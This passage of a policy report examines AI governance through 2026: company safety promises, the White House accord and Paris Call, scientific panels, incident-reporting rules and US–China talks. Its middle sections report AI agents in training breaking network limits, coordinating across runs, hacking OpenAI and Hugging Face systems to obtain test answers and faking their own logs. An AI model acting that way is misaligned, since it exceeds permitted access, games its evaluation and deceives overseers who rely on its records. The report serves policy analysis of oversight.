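METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft. METR's count was still 12 that December. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral AI. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full.

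Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a dispute about what the companies had promised. Google made the model available to the public but published its safety report only weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. The commitments did not define "release", so each side could defend its reading, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

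Companies have also changed their frameworks under competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In its 2026 revision it dropped the promise to do so unilaterally, because a pause by one developer would achieve little if others carried on. These changes follow the logic of the assurance game, in which each party is willing to cooperate only if it expects the others to do the same.

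Some companies still show restraint without a guarantee that rivals will do the same. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories meet comparable standards.

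OpenAI therefore proposes shared capability thresholds, and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to dispute on a fixed text, but developers split text into pieces differently, so they would have to convert their scores before comparing them. It also does not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is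 doing.

### Scoring companies against their promises

The best study of whether companies keep their promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that seven American companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. These included testing by outsiders, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. The number of companies later grew to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring system and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

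OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in that area, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, a firm with excellent but secret security would also score zero. That secrecy still weakens the promise, because outsiders cannot distinguish such a firm from one that did nothing.

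A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), graded 12 of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 52%. Most of the frameworks do not state in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, or specify the capabilities at which it would stop development. Some of the criteria go beyond what the companies had promised, so a low score does not necessarily mean a broken promise. But a company that set no threshold for stopping did break its promise, because the Seoul text asked for one.

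The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety research and governance as well as their promises. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies from A to F, using public information and survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers were in the D range. No company got better than a D on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, so the ranking is more informative than the letters. All the studies found wide differences between companies that had made the same or similar promises.

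### The White House accord of September 2026

In August 2026, the White House met leading AI companies to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public text, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

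The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. It says each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

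The clause on hacking goes further than earlier promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links it to the escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar incident at Meta. The accord also covers training, so it applies to models that customers have never used.

But the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and the auditor's findings go to the board, with no promise to publish them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a friendly auditor to check undemanding controls and still comply. Trump himself described the accord as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

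Days earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out conditions for credible outside evaluators in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and control what they publish. Companies should also use several evaluating organisations and let them report disagreements. The accord uses the word "independent" but includes none of these conditions, though the companies could still adopt them when they meet to write their standards.

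### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had far fewer signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or civil society groups. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

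*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. Britain's prime minister also attended without signing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

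The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the framework would draw on the Network's work and cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, and governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

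Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access, and build ways to shut models down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The promise on liability could matter a great deal, because liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful. Governments would need to pass legislation to keep it.

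| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Six American companies and President Trump | Six states, ten companies, four other groups |
| When to stop | Each company sets its own threshold | Not specified | No shared limit |
| Outside checks | Company explains outsiders' role, if any | Independent auditor | Qualified independent evaluators |
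| What the public sees | Safety framework | No promise to publish | Model risks and non-sensitive test results |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None | None |

The Paris Call is more open than the White House accord and involves governments outside the United States. However, Google and Meta have signed only the White House accord, and no Chinese company has signed either text. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement. The Élysée set no timetable or sanctions, so a signatory could fail to contribute to the repository without missing a deadline or facing a penalty.

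### How published thresholds became law

A company promise can become a legal duty, as happened with risk thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published risk frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to other companies. The EU's AI Act required the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it arranged the Code of Practice, and both the Code and California's 2025 law now require such frameworks. According to the California law's opening findings, major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, but not all of those developers reported enough.

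The documents support a link between the voluntary practice and the laws, but they do not show that the Seoul summit was decisive. EU negotiators had settled the main duties for models with systemic risk in December 2023, five months before the summit. The summit did help establish how companies would carry out those duties.

The change from promise to law also means that in California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the framework, so the law penalizes breaking promises more than making weak ones. This even gives cautious companies a reason to make their promises vaguer.

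### Whether promises prepare for law or delay it

Some supporters of voluntary texts treat them as a first step. In Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron says that France will promote European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, and describes this as the start of frontier AI regulation. The companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. Three months after the companies made them, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety data with the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so only the voluntary commitments remained.

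Opponents reply that a promise lets a government appear to have acted. The 2026 accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump presented it as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

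The companies' own statements are mixed evidence. At the G7 meeting in Évian in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI safety should not be left to companies and called for an international forum to set testing standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). But in 2024 OpenAI had opposed a California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. The governor vetoed the bill, and the 2025 law that replaced it focuses on disclosure. OpenAI has since promised both outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call, which does not fine companies that break their promises.

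Company promises seem to have helped most where legislators already intended to act. In Europe and California, company frameworks gave officials a working model to copy and made it harder for developers to argue that the duty was impossible to meet. In Washington, where the president opposed new rules, the 2026 accord did not itself create pressure to pass any. No one can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without it. A fairer test of the accord will be whether its signatories publish their auditors' findings, since legislators would need that evidence to decide which of the four controls to make compulsory.

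## Shared scientific assessment and incident reporting

Governments that negotiate over AI need evidence that both sides trust. If the US government announced that a Chinese model was too dangerous to release, the Chinese government would suspect a commercial motive, and US officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning. Two international groups of scientists now assess the evidence for many governments. A few jurisdictions also require developers to report serious incidents, which could give those scientists more facts.

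Shared evidence can help even when governments want different policies. Under the W/(W + D) rule described earlier, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the probability of disaster exceeds 10%. Suppose two governments agree about those stakes, but one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 20%. Research that moved both estimates to 15% would make restraint stable. If it moved both to 5%, the governments would at least know that an agreement needed penalties. Research cannot settle, however, how much a government should value winning.

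### The two assessments

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Contributors to the latest edition include researchers from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and Concordia AI in Beijing.

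The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote in August 2025 (UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025)). In February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote on appointing the panel's members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Even so, two of the 40 experts are from the United States (IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*).

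| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Authors | More than 100 experts, under Bengio | 40 experts with three-year terms; Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs |
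| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Who controls the text | The experts | The experts |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Output | Roughly yearly editions, with short updates | Yearly reports, with briefs on urgent subjects |

Governments cannot edit either group's findings, but they influence who takes part. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert on the UN panel because of the expert's links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Because Bengio has a role in both groups, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected scientists would be.

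The UN panel can claim to speak to every country, including the many that have no institute able to test a frontier model. Its main political weakness is that the country with the most frontier developers opposed it. It also cannot study military AI, which rival governments may fear most.

### The panel's findings in July 2026

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need good evidence to regulate AI well but may not have clear evidence until it is too late to act.

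*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, in The Straits Times, reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, though shortages of energy and good data may slow this. At that rate, AI could handle tasks three to eight times as complex a year later. A yearly report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared, which is a good reason for the panel to publish shorter briefs as well.

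### The breach of Hugging Face

The panel devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the breach of Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed the limits on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and no human directed the individual steps.

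About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. People stopped these agents, but the panel concluded that this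 does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, so its brief cannot be used for the probability in the W/(W + D) rule. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments. It made no recommendations, although Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) suggests that it did.

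The brief came out two months after OpenAI admitted its role, which is fast for an international body. But the panel cannot demand documents, and it relied on the two companies' disclosures, an outside investigation and earlier research. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had agreed with OpenAI to examine only 18 days of activity. They had also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The panel therefore had much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's.

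### What a reporting system needs

The panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Anthropic's experience supports this, as it might not have checked its own test runs without OpenAI's disclosure. Apparently prompted by that disclosure, it reviewed more than 140,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*).

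A reporting system must define what counts as an incident and how severe one must be to report. Officials will learn only about disasters already in the news if the threshold is too high, and may be overwhelmed by trivial reports if it is too low. Anthropic's review suggests that the number of reports would be manageable for break-ins, because a rule covering every intrusion into an outsider's systems would have produced only three reports from all the runs it covered.

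Incident reporting rules must set a deadline for reports and name a recipient with the staff and authority to act on them. Companies will want reports kept confidential because they may reveal trade secrets or security flaws that others could exploit. The recipient also needs a legal way to warn other governments, since the same flaw may exist in software abroad.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, makes incident reports easier to compare. Anyone who uses it must complete seven of its 29 fields, but it does not require anyone to report. The EU and California have made reporting a legal duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had done so for general-purpose AI by July 2025, a few months before California passed its law.

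| | OECD framework | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An event in which AI leads to harm; a separate category covers events that could have done so | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cyber breaches | Certain events that cause harm, and some deception by a model |
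| Threshold | Any actual harm | "Serious", with little guidance on how serious | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; for deception, a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Whoever adopts the framework | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State emergency office; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police |
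| Confidentiality | Left to the recipient | The Act protects trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests |
| Other governments | Shared format only | Countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU | The federal government; no mention of foreign ones |

The European Commission wants its separate rules for high-risk systems to align with the OECD framework (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). Companies may still be reluctant to report, so the Commission's template for frontier models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

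California requires very little detail in incident reports. Under the law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident and whether the company was using the model internally. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports without company names. Officials in other countries could read that summary, but perhaps not until a year after the incident.

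### Who had to report the breach

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it told the public the next day.

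| Rule | What OpenAI owed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Nothing | The OECD's incident monitor listed the breach from news reports |
| EU Act and Code | Probably a report to the AI Office by 25 July | OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public on 21 July |
| California's law | Nothing, according to the state; otherwise a report by 4 August | OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily |

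In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code must report a serious cyber breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Commission officials confirmed that OpenAI had informed them before disclosing the incident publicly (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), though this may not have been a formal report. The AI Office could not yet have fined OpenAI if it had stayed silent, because the office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

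It is less certain whether the Act covered the breach at all. Its definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) does not mention cyberattacks, so the breach would count only if the theft of data and credentials amounted to serious harm to property or infringed fundamental rights. The Act's exemption for testing before release could also apply, though it fits the unreleased model in OpenAI's test better than it fits the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this breach but that developers might not have to report future ones.

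Later cases have not settled the matter. OpenAI filed a formal report after thousands of agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, making 14,666 edits (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). It filed none for another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

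In California, a senior emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories require actual harm such as death or injury, partly because legislators narrowed the bill in 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

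Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that under this rule a developer has to establish deception and greater risk before it owes a report, yet officials need the report to find out about both. In late August, after the state had given its answer, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, though OpenAI could still deny that the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way as California, so their laws have the same gap.

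The deadlines are also flawed because they start only when the developer discovers the incident or its own part in it, which gives a company more time if it monitors its agents badly. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before it connected its agents to the attack. A better rule might start the deadline when a competent developer would have noticed, or set minimum standards for monitoring.

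No rule in the table would have required a government to warn foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential reports with countries that have signed a suitable agreement, and they urge the United States to use this provision. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could also carry warnings, but a government can pass on only what its companies have told it.

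### Whether the assessments changed any rules

There is no clear case of a government changing a binding rule because of either assessment. The strongest candidate is California, where a group of experts advising the governor cited the International AI Safety Report in 2025. The state's law refers to the group's work in its opening findings, but legislators might have written the same law without the report.

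The UN panel published its first findings after the EU and California had adopted their reporting duties, so the findings cannot have caused those duties. The panel's preliminary report served as background for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, which shows that diplomats had access to it but not whether it influenced them.

The official responses after the September brief are easier to explain by the breach than by the brief. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, but it had been in talks with both companies since July. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, under public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The questions from Congress and the bill to ban superintelligence listed in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* were also reactions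 to the incident.

This is only weak evidence that the assessments have no influence, since the brief is less than three months old and officials rarely say what persuaded them. The next opportunity may be in California, where OpenAI has asked legislators to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If they agree, the panel's influence will be hard to separate from that of the company and the breach.

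## What governments have agreed, and what divides them

Scientific assessments and incident reports can show every government the same dangers, but governments still have to agree on a response. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may train or release. Many other countries have pressed at the United Nations for stronger rules or a larger share of the technology.

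### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

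The nuclear statement is narrow. A military that uses AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets can still comply if a person gives the final order. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. Agreeing to the statement was also a small concession, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make the decision.

After Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026)). In September, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said afterwards that they wanted to open an "incident line". The next step would be shared protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups (Qazinform's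 *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*).

After the summit, each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, and the Chinese one is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The lists agree on the main points: the countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange by November and create a channel for AI incidents. According to the American list, the presidents also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

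Trump quickly set limits on the agreement. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, saying that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi had asked the two countries to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other (The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). Each position suits the country that holds it, because sharing helps the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead.

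### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said the American side expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be much easier to arrange than a limit on training, because the two countries could compare test methods without agreeing on a pass mark.

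Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

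Bessent went further and told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has only the general phrase about human control.

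| | In both governments' written accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | United States: the term "super intelligence". China: a memorandum on military crisis communication |
| November 2026 | No matching American text found | China: AI always under human control. Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

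If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons. But the White House had not released its own account of the meeting when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and China could reasonably deny having promised anything about conventional weapons.

The meeting also came three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, which it had generally permitted until then. China threatened countermeasures. The new rule may slow Chinese developers, but it gives Beijing less reason to accept a limit on training that would preserve the American lead.

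Any guardrails are more likely to be an executive arrangement than a treaty. A treaty would need the Senate's consent, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November.

### What the incident channel still lacks

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not settle either point.

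Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

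The choice between these definitions would affect which incidents qualify. The Hugging Face breach would qualify under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's, because the agents took data and credentials without causing harm on the scale of a closed hospital. Neither definition would clearly cover the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health database, because the target was outside both countries. Australia would need its own arrangement with Washington, or a channel that more countries could join.

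A low threshold would give both governments earlier warnings and more practice using the channel. It would also require them to admit more embarrassing failures, and either might start withholding reports. A high threshold would be easier to accept but would give less warning.

Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach shows the limits of such rules. California said its rules did not cover the breach, and even a strict rule would not have produced an immediate warning, because OpenAI did not at first realise that its own agents were responsible.

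The channel also needs staff who can judge a technical report at any hour. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. So far, Bessent and He, both economic officials, have done the public work, and neither government named an office in its September list that would send or receive a warning.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A notification is most valuable when the victim cannot tell which has happened. If a runaway American agent disabled part of the Chinese electricity grid, a prompt message from the US government could explain the cause and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered an attack might send the same one. Sisson thinks news of an incident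 affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Warnings can also reveal secrets. An engineer who learns how an agent entered one network may be able to enter others in the same way. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could first send a short message with the time, the affected systems and a contact, and share technical details only when the other side needs them to stop the damage.

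### Talks at the United Nations

Far more countries take part in the UN talks, but these have so far produced no limits on frontier AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments and others discuss civilian AI.

Most countries attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chair Rein Tammsaar counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

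The Dialogue has no power over developers, despite its wide attendance. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped establish both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can next review the bodies' mandates in 2027 or 2028. That review would be a chance to let the bodies work on norms. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that governments need not wait for all 193 members to agree before acting.

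In September, 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council had discussed AI since 2023, but on 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that humans lose control of them. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain and is therefore a matter of international security.

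The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and said the opposing view would help some major powers keep a technological monopoly (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026)).

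The UN Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. This weakens the MIRI draft's requirement that a state normally appeal to the Council before attacking a data centre. If the suspect were American or Chinese, its government could block any action by the Council.

#### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start work on a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Guterres wants governments to finish the framework within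 a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Governments have not accepted that deadline, and Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade them. A year is little time for 193 states to negotiate, but AI could change considerably in that time at the pace the UN panel reported. Guterres did not say whether the agreement should be binding. A voluntary one might be possible within a year, though much of it would repeat promises companies and governments have already made in Seoul and Paris.

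The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips, so that every country could use a basic amount of computing power. These pools could also make verification easier, because inspectors would have fewer and better-known sites to visit than if each country built its own.

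Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and would make this a condition of buying them. The switch could work for a model that runs on the company's servers, because the company can close the connection. It would not stop someone from running downloaded weights, or stop an attack from abroad by an agent that was not sold in Barbados. Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

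### The vote on Russia's draft

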